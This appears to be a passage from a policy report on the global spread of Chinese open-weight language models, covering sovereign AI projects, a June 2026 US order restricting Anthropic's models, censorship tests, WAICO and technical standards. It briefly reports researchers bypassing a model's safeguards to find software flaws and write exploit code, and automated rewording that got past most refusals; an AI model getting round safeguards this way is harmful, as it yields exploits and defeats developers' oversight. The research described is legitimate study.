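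The benefit depends on where the model runs. Most of the low prices in the table above come from foreign hosts, so an adopter that must keep its data in its own country usually cannot get them.

American cloud companies offer another solution, confidential computing, which lets customers process data without exposing it even to the cloud provider. At least two already sell it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), though some governments may find it too expensive. CNAS also warns that keeping all data in one country makes it vulnerable. When Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the region, the United Arab Emirates' data rules limited the use of backups abroad. A government that hosts a Chinese model at a single national site would face the same risk.

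### The June 2026 access order

Until June 2026, the risk that Washington might cut off access to American models was largely hypothetical. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

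Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several could find the same flaws and write the same code. One of these was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

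The order lasted less than three weeks, but no government had previously told a developer to restrict a model by nationality, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Experts at a 17 June workshop thought foreign governments were more concerned about an American "kill switch" than about the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The timing was also awkward for American diplomacy, because the State Department was expanding Pax Silica, a US-led bloc meant to reduce reliance on Chinese technology, that same month, according to Axios' *China's AI progress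 strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

Companies selling alternatives quickly took advantage. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and wrote that "a handful of rules" should not be able to take away frontier intelligence. Its shares rose more than 30% in a day. Lawfare reports that Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and expects the loss of trust to be hard to repair.

It is unclear how much new demand the order created for Chinese models. Zhipu's shares rose on news of a new model as well as on Anthropic's troubles. In the week of the order, most of which passed before it took effect, Chinese companies already had the four most used models on OpenRouter. By July they had the top six, but their share had been growing for more than a year. *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, an AFP story published by Asharq Al-Awsat, described growing interest in open models,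 especially Chinese ones, but that interest may not lead to use. Some buyers looked to other American suppliers. Japan, for example, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences.

Chinese companies also withdraw hosted models, usually for commercial reasons. Moonshot closed its K2 models to new API customers on 31 October and plans to retire them by the end of December, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. A company that built a product on K2 can download the published weights and keep using the model, which Claude customers could not do in June. But open weights do not guarantee access to future versions. Sharma argues that adopters' real dependence is on these versions, because they must keep returning to the same supplier for the next release.

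### Which models governments choose

The first edition of the CNAS index, published in April 2026, counted 139 sovereign AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reported that the total had reached 184 projects in 67 countries by the end of June. Most build data centres or other infrastructure, and about a third involve models.

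Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, analyses the first edition. Of the 50 language-model projects in that edition, 23 said which existing open-weight model they had used as a base. Several used more than one, for 36 uses in total. Llama accounted for 14, Mistral for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Qwen for five and OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, for three.

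More projects have used Qwen since the start of 2025. Before then it appeared in only one, Singapore's. It gained one in each quarter of 2025 (two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates), and the August edition adds one in Egypt. That edition also lists Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, which the Chinese company 01.AI helped to build, reportedly on a base model that 01.AI has not published. Llama still appears in 14 projects, as it did in January, so it does not seem to have gained any in the first half of 2026. About three-fifths of the foreign base models are still American.

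This is a much weaker position for China than its 70% share of new derivatives on Hugging Face. One likely reason is that many government projects chose a base when Llama was the leading open model, and changing it means repeating much of the work. Individual developers can switch to whatever model is best that month. The index also counts a small research programme the same as a national service, and most model projects either train from scratch or do not disclose a base.

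Meta may not keep its lead among governments. For safety reasons, it has decided not to publish the weights of its newer Muse Spark model in its current form. Consensus Drift calculated that if Qwen kept gaining one project every three months, Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new government models by the end of 2027. That assumes Alibaba keeps publishing suitable models, which is uncertain now that it sells some of its best ones only as a service.

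Governments can also train their own models. The number of projects doing so has more than doubled since the end of 2024, to 21, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, and all are far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for specific jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did better than Meta's Llama Scout.

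### Announcements and working systems

Singapore has one of the best-documented national programmes. It is a rich country, but its SEA-LION models serve the languages of Southeast Asia, most of which is poorer. AI Singapore, the government-backed body that runs the programme, has adapted models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, although the programme is sometimes described as having moved from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen. Because it uses several suppliers, adding Qwen did not make Singapore dependent on Alibaba. Sharma considers the mixture a deliberate hedge against dependence on either the United States or China.

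The most ambitious government-linked model built on Qwen is K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates. The university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released this reasoning model, based on Qwen 2.5, in September 2025. A few months earlier, the Emirates had announced Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with American partners. Choosing a Chinese base model evidently did not require the country to give up American computing power.

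Malaysia backed away from its best-known commitment to a Chinese model within a week. In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that the country would adopt Huawei's AI chips and use DeepSeek as a national "sovereign" model. Two days later, according to The Wire China, the trade ministry said the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. Sharma attributes the retreat to American pressure, while a lecturer at the University of Malaya pointed to poor communication between ministries. Both explanations could be true.

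Other Malaysian projects got further. In August 2025 the deputy prime minister launched NurAI, a chatbot designed to follow Islamic principles, which the Malaysian company Zetrix presents as a collaboration with DeepSeek. The launch doesn't show how many people use it, however. YTL AI Labs trained its own family of models, Ilmu, on Nvidia chips and says it has learned from research published by Chinese labs. Meanwhile, the digital ministry is expanding its use of Google's AI products, and the 2026 national budget lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main companies building AI infrastructure and training programmes, without mentioning any Chinese company.

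In a small commercial example from Kenya, a company used Atoms, a product of the Chinese firm DeepWisdom, to build Yotu Health, a mobile app that helps people monitor their blood sugar and keep track of their medicines. China Daily presents it as a working app but gives no user numbers or evidence that it improves health.

Government projects in Brazil offer little evidence of a general move to Chinese models. The country's SoberanIA model was closed at launch. Sovereign AI development in Latin America is mostly limited to Brazil and Chile, where current efforts still build on Llama, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Brazilian companies may well use Chinese models without their government's involvement, as Alteredverse does in Singapore.

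### Chips, power and engineers

Sharma's main objection to the enthusiasm for free weights is that they are useless without chips, data centres and skilled staff, which cost far more. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is a 160-gigabyte download and V4 Pro is 865 gigabytes, according to PromptCost's *DeepSeek V4 Released April 2026*. Even V4 Flash needs several times the memory of an ordinary office computer, and a server with enough memory for one user may still be too slow for a thousand.

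Few governments in the Global South can pay for such machines on a large scale. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that CNAS found, and countries outside the top ten rarely spend more than a few hundred million dollars each. The University of Cape Town is building a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, and plans to serve around 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third. The annual budget of Indonesia's national research agency, which oversees plans for an AI supercomputer, would cover about ten days of the country's free school meals at the programme's highest estimated cost.

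Small models and cheap hosting partly answer this objection. The 27-billion-weight Qwen runs on a good laptop and is enough for many tasks, such as sorting documents or drafting replies. For larger models, a start-up can rent access for a few hundred dollars a month instead of running its own hardware. Poorer regions do seem to rely on models that others have trained. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East cites an index in which adapted open models make up nearly 80% of sovereign AI activity in Africa and Central Asia. Open weights save these countries the cost of training a model, though they still have to pay to run it.

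Indonesia shows why cheap access may not be enough for wide adoption. Lebang estimates that fewer than 10% of the country's technology companies use AI. Paratekno, a partner of Huawei's cloud business there, has signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten have shown interest in AI models. Alibaba offered free Qwen training and tokens to Damar Juniarto, who founded an independent AI research institute. But none of the students he worked with at ten universities used Qwen or DeepSeek daily. They mostly used ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks. An employee of a large Chinese technology company, speaking anonymously, compared its AI efforts in Indonesia to "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot". These are a few people's impressions, not a national survey, but they suggest that a shortage of skills and demand limits adoption more than price does.

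Cheap hosting also brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove. Alteredverse tests Qwen on its own servers and may move it to Alibaba's cloud once its products are public. It estimates that using Alibaba's servers has already cut its costs by 70 to 80%. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent together report 37 data-centre zones in Southeast Asia, against 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so they are well placed to win such customers. A customer that rents from one of them can take the model elsewhere, but will need to find another host it can afford.

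## How use of the models becomes political influence

Many analysts expect Chinese models to bring China soft power, the ability to get what one wants from others through attraction rather than payment or force. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, predicts that AI will reshape schools, courts and health services, and confer "vast soft and hard power" on the countries that spread it. This is a prediction, and it is not obvious why using Qwen to sort documents would lead a ministry to change its position on Taiwan.

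Use of Chinese models might become political influence in four ways. Good models may improve China's reputation. Their answers may favour Beijing's view of political subjects. They may bring customers to Chinese cloud and service companies that are then hard to leave. They may also draw governments into organisations that China leads. There is good evidence that the models restrict political content and that governments are joining China's new AI organisation. Evidence that this changes foreigners' opinions or their governments' decisions is much weaker.

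### Prestige and goodwill

China's image abroad has improved while its models have spread. The American polling organisation Pew interviewed more than 42,000 people in 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026. People in 25 of those places viewed China more favourably than the United States, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Polls* (2026). China had never before led in a majority of the surveyed countries in more than two decades of Pew's polling.

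Several details suggest that AI had little to do with this shift. Opinion of the United States fell as opinion of China rose, so part of China's lead comes from American unpopularity (Miner, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). China's largest gains were in Spain, Canada, Indonesia, Italy and Greece, and only Indonesia belongs to the Global South, where China concentrates its AI diplomacy. Pew also finished its interviews before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July.

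People in countries with lower income per head tend to have better views of China. The Pew Research Center found that 90% of Pakistanis saw China favourably, compared with 11% of Japanese. Singapore is an exception because it is rich but fairly friendly to China. It has also built a national model on Qwen, but we can't tell from one country whether either fact led to the other. In most countries, younger people like China more than older people do. They may well use more AI too, but Pew has found that age gap for many years.

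A second Pew report, from September, was about AI itself and drew on interviews with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. Respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). This finding is more relevant here, but people who already like China may trust it on AI for that reason.

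Recognition of China's technical ability has grown, even in the United States. More than a third of Americans now consider China the world leader in AI, according to *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026). But Americans can respect China's skill without feeling goodwill towards it, and that respect may make them keener to compete. Chinese officials also use the models to impress people at home. They presented Kimi K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, although some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026).

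Open weights also do little to advertise a country to the general public. Someone who talks to a Qwen-based character in a Singaporean virtual world may never learn which company trained the model. Any prestige China gains is therefore mostly among the developers and officials who choose models, a small group whose choices affect many other people. No published study appears to have compared people's opinions of China before and after they began using its models.

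### Tests of political content

Chinese law requires AI companies to restrict political content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu (2026), describes 2023 rules that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid it to harm the nation's image or undermine national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, then audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

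In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The test used politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

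That ratio does not show how common such answers were. The US government also had an interest in the result, and in the same announcement the commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI used a larger set of questions when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a score of about 26% in Chinese, similar to the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, an update of DeepSeek's R1. But the score was only 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic scores matter more than the Chinese one for influence in Latin America and the Middle East. CAISI's May 2026 report on a newer model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*,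 gives results for capability and cost but no political score.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) also found that language matters. It collected 1,200 answers in each language from R1 and from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, 6.83% of R1's answers contained Chinese propaganda, compared with 4.83% of o3-mini-high's. In English the gap disappeared. R1's rate in Simplified Chinese was about 1.4 times o3-mini-high's, far below the fourfold difference CAISI found, which shows how much such ratios depend on the choice of questions.

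American models pick up some of the same material from their training data. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* study that found major models rate governments more favourably in the languages of countries with tighter media control. China may therefore have some influence over what chatbots write in Chinese even where nobody uses a Chinese model.

Refusals and errors are more common than outright propaganda. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the questions and Baichuan's 60%, while GPT-4o refused none. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the models from outside China.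 One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap on more sensitive ones. Pan and Xu caution that their observational study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

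A more recent experiment tested whether the restrictions apply to politics in general or to China in particular. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the cities and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

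| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people (59.7%) than requests to express an opinion (32.6%), even when the activity supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors are more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

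The restrictions could also affect politics outside China. In the experiment, the Chinese models refused about a quarter of the requests about a foreign democracy and the American models refused none, so a campaigner in Nairobi might get less help from a Chinese model than from an American one. But the foreign cities in the experiment included Washington and Atlanta, and models may treat African politics differently.

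Tests that count only refusals miss some restrictions. In Chinese, the models often gave heavily qualified advice or recommended official channels instead of openly refusing a request. Liu and colleagues found such evasions in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

Chinese models are not unusually willing to write propaganda on request. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from media linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a harmful post in 61.7% of cases, compared with 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.2% for Claude Opus 5 and more than 87% for models from the French company Mistral. The Chinese models stood out in a second test, where all except Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts about well-founded claims critical of China than about comparable harmless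 claims.

Together, these tests suggest that a foreign user is more likely to encounter omissions about China than arguments in its favour. Most users may rarely encounter either, because tasks such as sorting invoices or writing code seldom involve subjects like Tiananmen Square.

### What retraining changes

A company can restrict a model's answers with filters on its own servers or by training the restrictions into the weights. Only the trained restrictions remain when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. The Liu experiment could not distinguish filtering from training because it tested the larger Chinese models through their providers.

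Other research shows that at least some of the restrictions are in the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the basic version of Qwen2.5, which had only learned to predict text, with the finished version, which answers questions. The researchers trained the basic version to match the finished version's internal activity on harmless subjects. The match then held on every kind of subject they tested except politically sensitive ones about China. Meta's Llama 2 showed no such exception, so the difference probably came from Alibaba's later training of Qwen.

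*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature in both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek R1 model that the researchers associate with Chinese government positions. The researchers could strengthen or weaken this feature while the model answered 30 questions on subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research finding that R1's evasions persist across languages and carry over to models distilled from it. A developer who builds on one of these smaller models may therefore adopt these evasions without knowing it.

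Users who know about the restrictions can remove many of them. Some groups have trained R1 further on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid. Others have found and removed the weights most closely linked to censorship. Both methods reduced political refusals while largely preserving the model's abilities, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Users can also get around some refusals without retraining, by rewording their requests. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues searched automatically for new wordings and got answers to 74.5% of the English-language requests that the Chinese models had first refused.

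Users of open weights therefore have more control over a model's political content than customers of a closed service, if they choose to exercise it. A newspaper or education ministry has good reason to test and retrain a model, but a small company adapting one for customer service will probably leave its political answers as they are. This kind of Chinese influence depends on users not checking those answers.

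### Whether the answers change minds

Conversations with AI models can change opinions. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment on political and non-political subjects in which participants' average attitude score rose from 25.4 before the conversation to 35.8 afterwards. The effect was about the same whether the researchers presented the model as American or Chinese. Participants found the supposedly American model somewhat more trustworthy in human terms but considered both equally competent. Labelling a model as Chinese may therefore not be enough to protect people from its arguments.

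Television offers a closer parallel. *Foreign influencer operations*, a 2026 study of TikTok, cites research in 19 countries which found that watching CGTN, China's state-run international channel, shifts viewers' attitudes towards China. But CGTN exists to present China's view of the world, and most people use language models for other purposes.

The Carnegie essay argues that subtle design choices could lead models to present China favourably to millions of people, especially in education, without repeating official propaganda. Chinese models treat China differently, and conversations with a model can be persuasive, but nobody appears to have shown that ordinary use of Chinese models has changed what people in any country think of China. Such an effect would also require people to discuss China with the models fairly often, and CAISI found little sign of official narratives in the languages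 they would use.

American models have political leanings as well. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and rated how positive each description was. The ratings differed between models from Western countries, China, Russia and the Arab world. They also differed between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at users in China. Companies that want foreign customers may have a commercial reason to make their models less political.

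### Business for Chinese companies

A government can run free weights on its own machines without paying China, but renting Chinese servers creates a continuing relationship with a Chinese company. The Carnegie essay explains that cloud services give more political leverage than models because the provider can limit or cut off computing power, and a customer who wants to leave must pay for new infrastructure, software and training. The essay presents this as a reason for the United States to promote its own cloud companies, but the same reasoning applies to Alibaba and Huawei.

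Chinese cloud companies usually charge 20 to 40% less than American ones in Southeast Asia, where they already have more data-centre zones. Elsewhere they are much weaker. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own 59% of the world's capacity in very large data centres, and China does not make enough advanced chips even for its own needs. Countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia could therefore realistically come to depend on Chinese cloud companies, but this is less likely in Latin America.

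The developers' overseas sales are growing quickly from a low base. Cynthia Zhang, founding partner of the Hong Kong investment firm FutureX Capital, does not expect the developers to match the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic soon, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*. Use has grown faster than revenue. By 11 October 2026, Chinese models had processed more text than American ones on OpenRouter for 24 weeks in a row.

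Part of the money goes to American companies. Fireworks AI, a California company that hosts Chinese open-weight models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the agent platform Genspark are developing their own models from Chinese ones. They want to depend less on closed suppliers and have little reason to depend on a Chinese company instead. Distrust also limits Chinese companies' direct sales. Gu Zhaoqin, a partner at the Chinese law firm Duan & Duan, told Yicai Global that data rules are a major obstacle abroad, partly because of real privacy concerns and partly because of protectionism.

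There is no well-known case in which Beijing has threatened to cut off foreign AI customers to win a political concession. The clearest example of a government restricting access to AI is still the American order of June 2026. Chinese cloud services could give Beijing similar power over some customers, but its effect would depend on how many lack an affordable alternative.

### WAICO

China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, but no country formally announced its membership until 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Among the African and Asian founders are South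 Africa, Senegal, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and Malaysia.

The agreement's stated aims are broad. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), says that members will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", in keeping with the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance and remarks gave the organisation some international legitimacy but did not make it part of the UN.

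Alongside WAICO, China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. It also plans centres for AI applications aimed at members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese government website China.org.cn, calls these "tangible, practical commitments" and describes China as weaving "a web of mutual dependence". But 5,000 places is only 1,000 a year, or about ten per country if 100 countries took part. The places could help China build relationships with officials and engineers, but they would do little to relieve a general shortage of skills.

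At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi also proposed an open-source AI community that would cooperate on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South*. Such a community could connect free models more directly to a group of governments, but it has only been proposed, so it is not yet evidence of influence.

In Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Cheung and Wang argue that China's bid to lead AI governance would win little support without impressive models. They compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China set up in the 2010s to lend to developing countries. In both cases, they argue, Beijing created an international body with something useful to offer before Washington proposed an alternative. The bank offered finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models.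 They add that countries already have this access because the models are online.

The comparison between WAICO and the AIIB has limits. The AIIB can approve one loan and refuse another, which gives China, its largest shareholder, some power over borrowers. But anyone can download Qwen without joining WAICO, and a member that votes against China keeps its copy. The AIIB also attracted American allies such as Britain and Germany as founders. Chatham House describes all of WAICO's founders as countries of the Global South, which suggests that no rich Western country joined, although the term doesn't usually include Russia.

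WAICO's membership does not closely match the use of Chinese models. Brazil joined although there is little sign that its government's AI projects use them, and Malaysia joined a year after it backed away from plans to use DeepSeek as a national model. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela had close relations with Beijing long before Qwen existed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the day of the signing, so it could hardly have led any country to join, though earlier models may have made membership more attractive.

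Pax Silica, WAICO's American-led rival, has 24 signatories and focuses on supply chains for chips and critical minerals (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A government could therefore find something useful in both.

WAICO could still matter if it grows. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly with countries from the Global South. A large membership could help China claim to speak for developing countries on AI, including at the UN. But no published study appears to show that using Chinese models changes how a government votes there. Comparing the votes of countries that use the models with those that don't would not settle the question, because governments already friendly to China may be more willing both to adopt its models and to vote with it. Researchers would need to follow similar countries over time and see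 whether those that adopted the models voted with China more often afterwards.

### Whether open weights give China leverage

Open weights may be a poor way for China to gain influence, because it gives up control of a model when a Chinese company publishes the weights. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen on a server in Jakarta, raise its price or see what it is doing. Whoever runs the copy can retrain it to discuss Tiananmen Square, or replace it. Developers on OpenRouter already move quickly between models. Governments can use several suppliers at once, as Singapore does, or combine a Chinese model with American data centres, as the United Arab Emirates does.

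This is a strong argument against the idea that free models let China coerce their users, but a weaker one against the idea that they give China soft power, which by definition does not need coercion. A government that worries about an American "kill switch" may choose Chinese weights because China cannot withdraw them, and may think better of China for making them available. Technology executives warned that the June order could undermine the US government's own programme to promote AI exports, according to a Politico report that Zweifel-Keegan quotes. China may have gained some goodwill by comparison, although existing surveys cannot show how much.

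Sharma argues that users can also become dependent on future releases. Because few companies outside China release large open-weight models, adopters depend more on Chinese developers as a group than on any one company. That dependence would shrink if American or European companies released more of them. Cloud services create a stronger dependence, but only for customers who rent from Chinese providers.

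Zweifel-Keegan suggests that adopting the models could also tie a country to hardware requirements set by China. There is little sign of this so far. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on American Nvidia chips.

Future releases are therefore the main thing Beijing could withhold from users who run the weights themselves. Threatening to withhold them would hurt Beijing, because it would show adopters that access to Chinese models also depends on a foreign government. Chatham House expects even restrictions imposed for other reasons, such as keeping advanced technology at home, to reduce the models' appeal.

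## How use of the models shapes technical standards

A supplier can also gain influence without withholding anything, if its customers build around its conventions. Foreign developers who build around a Chinese model's conventions may later find Chinese chips and services the easiest to add. So far, Chinese open models have changed how other developers design models and have helped Chinese chipmakers at home. But the models still spread through American platforms and mostly use American interfaces.

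### De facto and formal standards

A technical standard is a shared way of doing something that lets products from different makers work together. A de facto standard prevails because most people use it. Adobe's PDF format became one because so many people exchanged documents in it, and in 2008 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as a formal standard. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which vote on drafts that expert committees prepare. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, does similar work for telecommunications. Countries usually don't have to follow these standards, but governments often write them into laws and contracts.

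A popular model could set a de facto standard if the makers of other models, chips and tools copied its conventions so that their products would work with it. Its developer could then propose those conventions to a formal body and point to the products that already used them. A company whose patents covered part of the resulting standard could also charge royalties to everyone who followed it.

China has done something like this with mobile networks. Sharma argues that decades of cheap network equipment helped China take the lead in patents declared essential to 5G and gave it the standing to propose a new internet architecture at the ITU. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because phones and base stations must follow the same specification to connect at all, while language models take in and return ordinary text. A ministry can replace Qwen with Google's Gemma without anyone else changing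 their equipment.

### "Using technology to carry rules"

The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei (2026) make an unusually explicit case for spreading rules through open models. Their paper, *从代码开源到权重开放* (From Open-Source Code to Open Weights), gives three strategic reasons for publishing weights: to spread a technical ecosystem, to protect China's security and sovereignty, and to gain an advantage under foreign legal rules. They expect publishing weights to offset American limits on computing power and help Chinese chips adapt faster.

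In Cheung and Wang's translation, the article argues that Global South countries that receive good models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". It calls this "using technology to carry rules" and says it is more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

This is an academic argument in a university journal, not a statement of government policy. However, Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policies do connect open AI to technical standards, interoperable interfaces and intellectual property rules. Those policies state an aim, but they don't show that foreign users of the models adopt Chinese rules.

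Using Chinese models probably doesn't, by itself, lead a country to adopt China's rules. Someone who downloads Qwen receives a file of weights and a licence, and neither requires the user to run China's safety tests or follow its data laws. The weights contain political restrictions, but users can remove many of them. A country would be more likely to adopt China's rules if it also used Chinese cloud services, accepted Chinese training for its officials or joined WAICO.

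### The "Two Loops" paper

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes two cycles that strengthen Chinese industry, one digital and one physical. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published the paper in March 2026.

In the digital loop, a company publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and Chinese labs build on the results. For example, ByteDance's video-captioning model, trained from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, became one of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025. In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use AI, which produces data that is not available on the internet and that developers use to improve the next models. Small models connect the loops, because a factory can adapt one cheaply and run it without the most advanced chips. Luong therefore argues that American export controls, which mainly restrict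 chips for training frontier models, miss much of China's advantage.

Foreign users contribute mainly to the digital loop, and only if they publish their work, because Alibaba receives nothing from a private copy. The physical loop could run on Chinese factories alone. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection using data from high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The paper does not say whether the factory used an open-weight model. It also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered".

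Most of Luong's claims about standards are conditional. Luong writes that if Chinese models become the usual starting point for developers worldwide, China would shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders. Luong suggests that Congress consider having NIST or the White House science office work on interoperability standards before that happens. American companies still dominated finished products when Luong wrote, and the paper cites a RAND study in which American services received 93% of visits to language-model websites in August 2025.

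### Model designs that others copy

Chinese influence is easiest to see in the internal design of models. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all earlier text to avoid recomputing them. With a long document, these results can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the results before storing them. This saves memory but requires an extra calculation, as the machine-learning researcher Raschka explains.

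Other developers have adopted the method. MLA or a close variant appears in 36 of the 138 models in an online gallery, according to Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. Most of the 36 are Chinese, but three are from France's Mistral, one is from India's Sarvam, and one is Russia's GigaChat 4. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which processes only selected parts of a long text, appears in 14 of the gallery's models. Moonshot, a DeepSeek rival, made one of these, K3.1 Pro, by converting 24 of K3's layers to sparse attention. Mistral Large 4 uses a modified version, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

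An older family of methods is still far more common, with 96 models in the gallery. It includes grouped-query attention, which came from Google researchers and which Alibaba's Qwen3 models also use. The gallery is one expert's selection, so these numbers don't show how many people use each design.

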